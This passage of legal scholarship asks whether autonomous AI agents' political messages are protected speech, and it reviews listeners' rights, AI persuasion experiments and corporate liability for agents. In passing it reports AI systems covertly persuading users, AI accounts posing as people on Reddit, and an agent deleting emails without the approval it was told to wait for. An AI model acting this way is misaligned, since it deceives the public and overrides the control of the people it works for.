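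- In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose considered a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court treated a platform's blocking of posts as protected but its personalised recommendations as unprotected. Two years earlier, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court had described such recommendations as the platform's own speech.

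Of these, *Kohls* bears most directly on political messages. It shows that using AI does not remove protection when a person decides to publish the result. None of the three rulings concerned political text that an agent wrote and published without human review. A suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University may provide a further test. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the company has invoked the First Amendment and that a victim's widow has asked the court to reject that defence.

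### How much control makes someone a speaker

Several scholars have proposed a point at which a person's connection to a machine's output becomes too weak for the output to count as protected speech. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, proposed one in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (2021). "Replicant", a word he took from the film *Blade Runner*, is his term for a system sophisticated enough to work out for itself what to say. Lessig argued that when a program merely carries out what the people who wrote it meant, its output is their speech, but that the First Amendment should not cover the output once the system makes the decisions about meaning. On this view, a company's claim to protection gets weaker as its software becomes more capable, which is a problem for companies that now delegate whole campaigns to software.

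Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reached a similar conclusion by considering each possible speaker. He argued that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text, because the AI has no rights; the developer, whose system can produce almost any text, does not mean to say any of it; and the user does not yet know what the answer will be. He added that models draw on human writing that audiences can read for themselves. This last point is weak in politics, because a voter who could read ten years of a legislator's votes may still learn something from a summary.

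Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy went further in *Speech Certainty* (2025). As Navaroli explains, they hold that people speak only if they know what they have said when they say it. Output from systems trained by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, fails that requirement. Their rule is clear but too broad. It would exclude spam filters and social media moderation along with chatbots, although *Moody* protects at least some automated moderation. It also fits poorly with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they had not read. The Court feared that the ordinance would lead booksellers to sell only books they had inspected. Its decision protected the distribution of books whose contents the seller did not know, although those books had human authors.

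Those who favour coverage point to choices that people made earlier. Stuart Benjamin argued in *Algorithms and Speech* (2013) that people who design an algorithm to make substantive editorial judgments still communicate through it, though they cannot foresee each result. He was writing about software that follows criteria its designers wrote. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson extended the case to language models in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argued that developers steer their models towards some kinds of content and away from others, that users speak through the models, and that users also have a right to receive the output. A trucking firm that rents a model cannot easily claim the developer's choices as its own, so it would have to argue that it is speaking through the agent.

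Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, defend that position. They think courts will protect AI text as an amplified form of human speech but will not treat the AI as a separate speaker, and they write that "the unpredictability of a speech-generating tool does not negate the user's speech". Their reasoning assumes that the user intends to convey a message, even if the tool distorts it. The instrument theory is most vulnerable in the delegated campaign, because the company may intend only to defeat certain legislators and have no message of its own, being indifferent to what its agent tells voters.

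Another argument for coverage is distrust of government. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned in a brief in *Garcia* that if chatbot output had no protection, officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting government decide what AI may say. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, agrees that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content but regrets this, because the doctrine may prevent states from protecting elections against large-scale deception. Distrust of government is a strong reason not to give officials unlimited power over machine-written political messages, but it does not show that every such message deserves the same protection as a citizen's pamphlet.

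### Crawford's test from copyright law

Crawford looks for a dividing line in copyright law. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author must be human. The court relied on the Copyright Act alone and left the constitutional question open, although Crawford describes the ruling as being about both the statute and the Constitution. The court also declined to consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had not raised that claim in time.

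*Thaler* therefore has little bearing on people who use AI as a tool. The Copyright Office has developed guidance for them, and Crawford takes two factors from it. The first is the amount and kind of human creative contribution. In an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde, the Supreme Court held that the photographer was the author, even though he used a camera, because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and draperies. The second factor is predictability. A person's claim to authorship is weaker when the output follows less from what they put in. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare can expect a poem on that subject, but the software determines the rhymes and the words.

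Crawford would have courts ask the same two questions before treating AI output as someone's speech. A journalist who drafts an opinion piece and uses AI to tighten the prose would pass easily. An artist who generates hundreds of images and combines some of them would have protection only for the selection and arrangement. A campaign operative who has a swarm of agents write, post and refine thousands of messages, without contributing to any of them, would fail. A website that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day with nominal review would presumably fail too, unless it could show its reviewers made real editorial choices.

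Two presumptions would make the test easier to apply. If a person presented drafts, prompts or chat logs showing a meaningful contribution, the court would presume that the person was speaking, and the other side would have to prove that the human role was a pretext. The court would presume that no person was speaking if the output was produced at a speed or scale that nobody could oversee, or from a vague command. A company could overcome this second presumption by showing that it had given the system detailed criteria, checked the results and got what it expected.

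The analogy with copyright has a serious weakness. Copyright is a benefit the state grants to encourage creative work, and refusing it silences nobody. Thaler could still print and sell his picture without copyright, but a state could forbid him to show it if the First Amendment did not cover it. Speaking also does not require authorship. A volunteer who hands out a party's leaflets is clearly engaged in political speech, even though he neither wrote them nor owns the copyright. A court that borrowed Crawford's two factors would therefore do better to treat them as evidence of whether a person chose to communicate something than as a test of who wrote it.

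### Applying the test to the four cases

Reviewed drafting passes the test if the manager really reads the texts. If applied literally, the copyright approach might protect only the manager's selection of texts and leave the state free to regulate their sentences. Brown reports a related view from the philosopher Sarah Fisher, who thinks ordinary users lack enough control over AI content to be its sole authors. But a manager who approves an advertisement adopts what it says, and *Kohls* suggests courts will treat that as enough.

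The delegated campaign fails as described. It closely resembles Crawford's example, in which Thaler tells his machine to "take down" politicians who want to regulate AI and leaves the targets, words and images to the software. The company could improve its position without reading every advertisement. Its managers could choose the legislators, approve the main criticisms and the sources for them, set rules about tone, and check samples each week. The agent would then be closer to the algorithm in Barrett's example of protected speech. But a company might have the agent write those instructions too, and the paperwork would then hide the fact that no human had made the decisions.

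For the lobbying agent, the result depends on how much of the letters' substance comes from people. Suppose the company's executives write a two-page statement of why they oppose a bill, and the agent adapts it to each legislator's district. The central message is theirs and the variations are fairly predictable, so the letters should pass despite their number. If the executives say only "get the bill defeated", the agent may invent a different argument for each recipient, perhaps telling one legislator that the bill is too strict and another that it is too weak. It would then be hard to identify any position the company was expressing beyond opposition to the bill.

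A company with no human managers has the weakest claim to protection. Crawford reads the corporate speech cases as protecting the human expression that passes through a company, and here there may be none. People might have written the agent's original goals, but their contribution is too remote if the agent later decides for itself to enter politics and picks a side. The company would have to rely instead on the listener-based argument.

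### General instructions, ghostwriters and chat logs

A company running a delegated campaign would reply that its instruction was itself expressive. An order to defeat a bill's supporters takes a political side, and in Barrett's protected example, software also carried out a general decision on its own. This argument is right about the decision to campaign but not about everything the agent later publishes. People who order the removal of posts promoting a candidate know what kind of post will be removed, whereas the company's managers may have no idea what their agent will allege. A law that stopped the company from campaigning against the bill's supporters would therefore burden a human political choice. Requiring a person to approve each advertisement would interfere with that choice much less, although it would slow the campaign and a court might still ask the state to justify it.

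Companies could also point to ghostwriters. Chief executives put their names to articles they did not write, and nobody doubts that the articles are speech. But a human writer usually chose the words, and the executive adopted them. Even at a public relations firm with complete discretion, people decide what to say, and they have rights of their own. Ghostwriting shows that words can be protected speech when the principal did not choose them, but not that they are protected when no human did.

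Crawford's test also creates a practical problem, because courts would have to examine prompts, drafts and logs to find out who contributed what. Judges already make comparable inquiries. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a public figure suing for defamation to question journalists about their editorial decisions and state of mind. But a defamation plaintiff must first allege a harmful falsehood. Under a threshold test, officials could demand a company's internal records just to determine whether it had any free-speech rights, and a legislator attacked in an advertisement would have a motive to encourage such demands. Navaroli raises a similar concern about journalists, whose prompts and unpublished drafts might be open to subpoena. Crawford's presumption in favour of speakers would help a small publisher that keeps drafts more than a company that publishes at high volume,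 which would start with the presumption against it.

The wording of a ban would matter too. Crawford imagines a state that prohibits autonomous AI electioneering. To enforce such a law, officials would have to read each message and decide whether it concerned an election. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a restriction that depends on a message's subject normally faces strict scrutiny. Crawford answers that *Reed* is irrelevant if the output is not speech. That answer would be dangerous if it allowed a state to ban only automated messages that criticise incumbents. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that government may not single out disfavoured ideas even within a category of speech it may otherwise prohibit, such as insults likely to provoke a fight. A court could apply the same principle to agents, because the state's bias would still harm the people who set an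 agent's political goal.

A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating how messages are sent, regardless of their subject. Federal law has long restricted automated calls to mobile phones. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups that wanted to make such calls challenged the restriction because Congress had exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. The Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it favoured one subject over others, but left the general restriction in force. A similar limit on unsolicited messages that agents send without human review could apply to advertisers, charities and campaigns alike. The state would still have to justify the limit, but it would not have to persuade a court that political messages are not speech.

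## Whether listeners' rights protect machine speech

Even if nobody at a company chose its agent's words, the company can argue that a law suppressing the agent's message violates the audience's rights. On this argument, people have a constitutional right to receive political information whatever its source, even if the message has no speaker. Character Technologies relied on listeners' rights in *Garcia*, where Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

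### Foreign mail and drug prices

In 1962 Congress ordered the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist political propaganda unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphleteer, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Justice William O. Douglas relied on the addressee's rights, not the sender's. He reasoned that people in sensitive jobs, such as schoolteachers, would hesitate to tell a government office that they wanted communist literature. Justice William Brennan added that the First Amendment might not protect a foreign government's propaganda, but that Americans' right to receive it was enough to defeat the law.

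In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers successfully challenged a state law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the First Amendment protects a communication's recipients as well as its source, and that a patient may care more about drug prices than about the day's most urgent political debate. Two years later, *Bellotti* applied similar reasoning to corporate political speech.

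Blackmun also wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", which makes it harder to argue that machine speech is protected. *Lamont* shows that an audience may win even if the sender lacks constitutional rights, but *Virginia Pharmacy* suggests that some kind of sender must want to communicate. Neither case establishes how a court should treat a political message that no person wrote or read before it went out.

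### Applying the argument to AI

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that listeners have a better claim than AI developers do. They reason from the purposes of free speech, as *Siri-ously 2.0* does. They add that courts have protected commercial advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the audience's sake. They also point out that the government could not ban Machiavelli's works, even though courts say dead people have no constitutional rights. This example is weaker than it looks, because Machiavelli chose his words and living publishers choose to sell them.

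Lessig had objected that *Bluman*, the ruling on election spending by foreign citizens, shows that listeners' interest in speech is not always enough to protect it. One of the plaintiffs wanted to hand out flyers supporting President Obama in Central Park, and he lost despite the interest of the New Yorkers who might have read them. Volokh and colleagues reply that *Bluman* reflects special rules about foreigners' part in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact. They are probably right, but their reply is less reassuring for a company without human managers, because a court might extend *Bluman* to it. The company's agents might then be free to publish articles about a bill but not to buy advertisements that urge a legislator's defeat.

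Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, starts from an imaginary statute: "No bot may speak ill of the president." Bots have no rights, but Sunstein calls it an "abhorrent conclusion" that the statute therefore violates nobody's, and he relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) to avoid it. In that case, the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter the country, but the Court agreed that the case involved the professors' right to hear him. Sunstein infers that the government must justify any restriction on speech that people want to hear, even if the speaker has no rights.

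But the professors lost because the Court accepted the government's stated reason with very little scrutiny. The case also involved a human speaker, Mandel. Sunstein calls it an unanswered question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear from AI. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes scholars as still divided. Sunstein's argument is most convincing against laws that suppress one side, since a ban on automated criticism of the president would distort what voters hear regardless of who wrote it. It is weaker against a neutral rule, such as a requirement that a person approve any message an agent sends to more than a thousand people, because courts often uphold neutral rules that serve a significant interest and leave other ways to communicate.

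### Human speakers, standing and monkeys

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Crawford objects that the older cases involved human speakers whom the government had cut off from a human audience. She writes that you may enjoy whale song without having a constitutional right to it. But whale song contains no political claims. Mei draws a more useful line between content that bears on democratic self-government and functional output, such as car alarms or GPS directions, which conveys no ideas. The delegated campaign also has something close to Blackmun's willing speaker, because the company pays to send the messages and wants people to read them. Crawford's objection is much stronger against a company with no human managers, because a court would have to accept a legal entity run by software as the willing speaker, and none of the older cases goes that far.

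*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) limits who can bring a listener's claim. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They claimed, among other things, a right to hear what others would have posted. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, called this theory "startlingly broad" and held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a concrete injury of one's own. A listener needs a specific connection to the speaker, like the one the professors had with Mandel.

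Crawford concludes that a general right to listen to AI is unlikely to succeed, and she is right about lawsuits by ordinary voters. A voter who never received an agent's advertisement can hardly show what he missed. But *Murthy* concerned who may sue, and it did not abolish the right to receive information. A subscriber to an AI-written newsletter would probably have a close enough connection to sue. A company facing a fine for its agent's advertisements has its own injury, so it could ask the court to consider its readers' rights, as Conway allowed in *Garcia*.

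In February 2026, Paula Xinis, a federal judge in Maryland, decided a lawsuit over macaques in a government laboratory. PETA, an animal rights group, claimed a right to "listen" to the monkeys and demanded a round-the-clock audio and video feed of them. The Spokesman-Review reported that the lawsuit relied on the Virginia pharmacy ruling. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Right to Force Government to Provide Live Feed* (2026), Xinis found no authority for treating the animals' sounds and movements as protected speech, and no specific connection between PETA and the macaques.

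Crawford overstates the decision by citing it as a holding that the right to listen does not extend to non-human speakers. Xinis dismissed the case because PETA lacked standing on the facts it had pleaded, and on a separate ground of administrative law. PETA was also asking the government to create a broadcast, whereas a company would be asking it to stop blocking messages that already exist. The case mainly shows that a judge will want precedent before recognising a non-human speaker, which PETA could not supply in 2026.

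### Listeners' interests as a reason to regulate

An argument based on what audiences need can also support laws that protect them. Helen Norton, who co-wrote *Siri-ously 2.0*, has developed this reply in work such as *Powerful Speakers and Their Listeners* (2019). Government may require honesty and disclosure from advertisers, doctors and lawyers, partly because their listeners know less than they do. If the First Amendment covers machine speech only for the listeners' sake, a rule against machines that deceive people or flood them with messages serves the same interest that justified coverage. Volokh and colleagues partly concede this, saying that disclosure rules "may fit well" with protection based on listeners. Brown describes a similar division in philosophy over whether a citizen's right to information requires the state to leave publishers alone or to intervene, for example by making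 media present opposing views fairly.

Norton's reply works best for rules that give people information or let them refuse messages. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop further mailings from a sender whose advertisements they found offensive. A legislature could similarly let voters opt out of messages from AI agents. The sender would then lose only readers who did not want to hear from it.

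A rule that limits how much a company says, or how well it persuades, would face much stronger precedent against it. The Court in *Buckley* called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the voices of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", and in *Bellotti* it added that advocacy's power to persuade voters "is hardly a reason to suppress it". In *Moody* it again refused to let a state correct the balance of private opinion. Norton's clearest examples come from commerce and the professions, where courts accept that an audience may need protection, while in political debate courts generally expect people to judge for themselves.

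A defender of regulation could answer that the justices were thinking of advocates whom an audience could recognise and argue with. Whether AI agents differ enough from such advocates to matter is partly a factual question.

### How much AI persuades people

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments that pay people to chat with a model. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Each model argued for a set position, and the researchers compared participants' views afterwards with those of a control group. An average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed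 at the start. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results give less reason to fear that an agent will win votes by writing to each person differently, although doing so would still hide the campaign from opponents. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from conversation, but in the larger study a chat with GPT-4o persuaded people 41 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

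The models in the *Science* study were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30 percent were inaccurate, against 16 percent on average. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, however, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. A law that removed the falsehoods might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect intact.

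In experiments, AI chatbots have shifted opinion more on a policy than on candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* (2025), in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than an average political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effects in a real campaign could differ.

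*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven leading models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people of varying skill in 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

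If models' advantage comes from supplying more information faster, a law that removed it would have to slow them down or shorten what they write. Either would limit the quantity of political speech, the kind of restriction that *Buckley* and *NRSC* make hardest to justify.

Models can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The set-ups that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. A company may therefore find an agent more useful for mobilising its supporters than for converting opponents. Signing a petition takes little effort,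 though, and the researchers had paid people to take part.

A field experiment suggests how much that last limit matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three states a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a simple question about supporting the policy, the open conversation had an effect of about 21 percentage points, while the covert chatbot's effect was about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

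The main reason was that the subject seldom came up. It never came up for four in ten of the people assigned to covert persuasion, even after the researchers added prompts about economic news. Those who did encounter it were not persuaded much, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. The experiment used a subtle instruction and a little-discussed policy, so it does not show the most a determined company could achieve. It also tested a chatbot that people had chosen to use, whereas the agent in a delegated campaign would mostly buy advertisements and post articles. An agent that texts voters and answers their replies is closer to the survey experiments, except that the voters, unlike the participants, are not paid to keep replying.

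### Coordinated AI accounts

An agent could also run hundreds of social media accounts that pose as separate people. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described such a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, mostly to promote dubious cryptocurrency websites. Crawford cites a *New York Times* report from April 2026 on hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, and the moderators learned of the accounts only when the researchers told them.

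There is much less evidence that such accounts change votes. The Zurich team abandoned publication after protests. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of Russia's human-run accounts in the 2016 election. They found that 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the posts, and they detected no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. In *Science* in 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned that swarms of AI accounts could keep up consistent identities, learn which messages work and create a false impression of public agreement. The technology for this largely exists, but its effect on elections is still a forecast.

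### What would count as harm in court

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is the best guide to which of these findings would help a government defend a law. The Supreme Court struck down a statute against lying about military medals, and Justice Kennedy's lead opinion explained that the law usually punishes a falsehood only when it is tied to a "legally cognizable harm", such as fraud or defamation. Proof that an agent can move opinion by 16 points would not meet that standard, because persuading voters is the purpose of political speech. A high rate of inaccurate claims would not meet it either. Federal appeals courts have struck down Minnesota and Ohio laws against false campaign statements, partly because they did not want officials to judge political disputes.

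Evidence about particular acts would be more useful. A state could act against an agent that gave voters the wrong election date, since the Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about voting procedures. It could also act against threats to voters, fraudulent requests for donations and, within constitutional limits, libel of a legislator. Sunstein points out that unprotected speech remains unprotected when AI produces it, and that a court could order someone to stop such speech even if no person planned it. Damages are harder to justify because they may depend on what the people responsible knew.

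It is uncertain whether fake accounts are protected. *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protects people who hand out anonymous leaflets, but withholding a name is different from pretending to be many people. A legislature could argue that invented voters deceive the public about how many people hold a view. Evidence that people relied on the deception, for instance by giving money to a movement that did not exist, would help establish a recognised harm. A study showing only that the accounts' arguments were convincing would not be enough, because under *Bellotti* the persuasiveness of speech does not justify restricting it.

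## Who answers for what the agent does

If a company's AI agent falsely accuses a legislator of taking bribes, the legislator would sue the company, because the software owns nothing and cannot be a defendant. A judge would then have to decide whether the accusation was the company's act and whether the company knew it was false. The judge would rely mainly on agency law and rules about corporate knowledge, which courts developed for companies that act through people.

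### Instruments and agents

A legal agent must agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty, and may have to pay for going beyond what the principal authorised. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software does not agree to anything and cannot suffer the penalties that discipline human agents.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of judge-made law carry great weight in court, wrote in 2006 that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, what an AI agent does is the act of the company using it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but notes that the Institute qualified it with "at present" and cited only one article. Some scholars would apply agency law to software that uses discretion as an employee does. Simon Chesterman,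 whom Kolt quotes, objects that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority, so agency law would not help the victim when software did something its user never expected. His objection is a good reason to keep the instrument view, because a company could not argue that an instrument had exceeded its authority.

Calling the agent an instrument does not make the company liable for every accident, because people who use tools carefully are often not liable for the harm they cause. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that Anat Lior would instead apply strict liability. She reasons from the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, however careful the employer was.

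Companies have so far had little success arguing that their software acted alone. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A 2025 California statute rules out a similar defence. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

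### Authority to buy and to sign

Congress addressed automated contracts in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code (2010), defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without human review at the time. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so courts must decide.

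Under an Ohio statute reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew the terms. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, gives the everyday example of a colleague's pay rise that was binding although a computer had processed it in bulk and possibly no human knew the amount.

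Courts that borrowed from agency law would look for two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the principal tells the agent to do and whatever that instruction reasonably implies. An order to spend $5 million defeating certain legislators, for example, implies permission to buy advertising. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe the agent may do. Suppose the company privately capped its agent at $50,000 per television station but gave it a company email address and a payment account. A station that sold it $200,000 of airtime could reasonably have believed the purchase was authorised, and the company would probably owe the money.

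Private limits may also fail in practice. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. A principal can also ratify an act by accepting it afterwards, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains. A manager who discovers an unauthorised attack advertisement and knowingly lets it run has probably ratified it on the company's behalf.

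The E-SIGN Act applies to business, consumer and commercial transactions, so it helps show who must pay for an advertisement. A court would need other law to decide whose speech the advertisement is, or who is liable for any libel in it.

### Developers as shadow principals

Companies mostly rent agents whose behavior a developer has already shaped. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers exert persistent and largely hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Agency law does not adequately account for such a party, and she proposes adapting it rather than abandoning it. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that companies that host the model or build applications on it also influence what the agent does. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, extend the idea to platforms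 and advertisers.

Most of this work concerns shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss an Amazon agent that buys goods from other shops for its users, who are not told how it weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. They want developers in such cases to owe users a duty of loyalty. The conflict of interest could be just as serious in politics. A trucking firm trying to influence a bill might rent an agent from a developer that is lobbying on the same bill. If training had made the agent gentler towards the developer's allies, the firm might never find out.

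Influencing what the agent says does not usually make the developer the speaker, since the developer has taken no position on the legislators and the firm can still claim the message. But if the agent libels people because of a design defect, the developer may owe part of the damages. Stanford Law School also describes a way to bring providers within ordinary agency law, by treating the company that supplies the software, rather than the software itself, as the customer's agent. The company is a legal person and can owe duties, much as a campaign consultancy does.

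### Claiming the speech and disowning the harm

A company might tell one court that a ban on its agent's advertisements violates its freedom of speech, and tell another that a false advertisement was the software's doing. Critics argue that a company claiming the right to speak through its agent should also answer for what the agent says, because the company chose the tool, paid for the message and hoped to gain from it. Human speakers, they argue, have a right to speak and still answer for libel and fraud. If a company could have the right without the responsibility, its safest policy would be never to read what its agent wrote. The doctrine of judicial estoppel can also stop a party that has won a case on one position from taking the opposite position later.

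Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, fears that symmetry would be no safeguard, because AI companies could invoke *Citizens United* to claim their systems' output as corporate speech and so become "virtually immune from ordinary regulation". This overstates what the ruling protects. A newspaper's articles are its own speech, yet it can still be held liable for libel under the applicable constitutional standard. A company that adopts its agent's words makes the plaintiff's case easier, because the plaintiff no longer has to prove whose words they were.

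Free-speech protection and liability arguably rest on different grounds. An employer pays for an employee's libel even if it didn't choose or endorse the words, because liability is meant to compensate victims and make businesses bear the risks they create. Free-speech protection serves other purposes, such as informing the audience and restraining government. A judge could therefore find that an agent's post expressed nothing on the company's behalf and still order the company to pay for the damage.

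That argument justifies imposing liability without granting a right to speak, but it gives much weaker support to a company that claims the right and denies the liability. A company that relies on its own right as a speaker accepts that the words are its own, so it contradicts itself if it then disowns them. It can avoid the contradiction by relying on its readers' rights instead, but readers gain nothing from being defrauded. The company's better defence is that it lacked the state of mind the law requires.

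### How a company can know something

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Many crimes have a similar requirement. Lying to a federal agency about an important fact is a crime only if the liar acts "knowingly and willfully", so it matters who knew that the lobbying agent's regulatory comments were false. In the delegated campaign, perhaps no employee knew that a given message existed.

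Courts have several ways to decide what a company knows:

- **Imputation.** In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had granted. The employees' knowledge and purposes counted as the company's.
- **Collective knowledge.** In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury prove fraud against the government this way.
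- **Wilful blindness.** Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), people count as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

The first two depend on human knowledge, and if no employee knew anything, there is no knowledge to add together. Wilful blindness would cover a manager who switched off the agent's logs after complaints, but not one who just trusted the agent. Recklessness in libel law is similar, since the Supreme Court requires serious doubts about the truth and has held that failing to investigate is not enough. A company therefore has some incentive not to check what its agent says. That incentive weakens once a legislator sends proof that an advertisement is false, because managers who then let the agent publish it again can hardly claim ignorance.

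Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed two ways to fill the gap. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argued that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposed treating an algorithm like an employee for liability purposes if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Suppose an agent's log shows that it retrieved a record of a legislator voting for a bill and then wrote that she had voted against it. Under either proposal, a court could find that the company knew the truth.

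When public officials sue for libel, *Sullivan* limits a state's power to attribute knowledge to a corporation. The case concerned a paid advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr., and stories in the newspaper's own files contradicted it. The Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, which had to be "brought home to the persons" responsible for publishing the advertisement. The question is harder when an agent has actually retrieved the contradicting record, but a state could not settle it by statute, because the actual malice rule comes from the Constitution.

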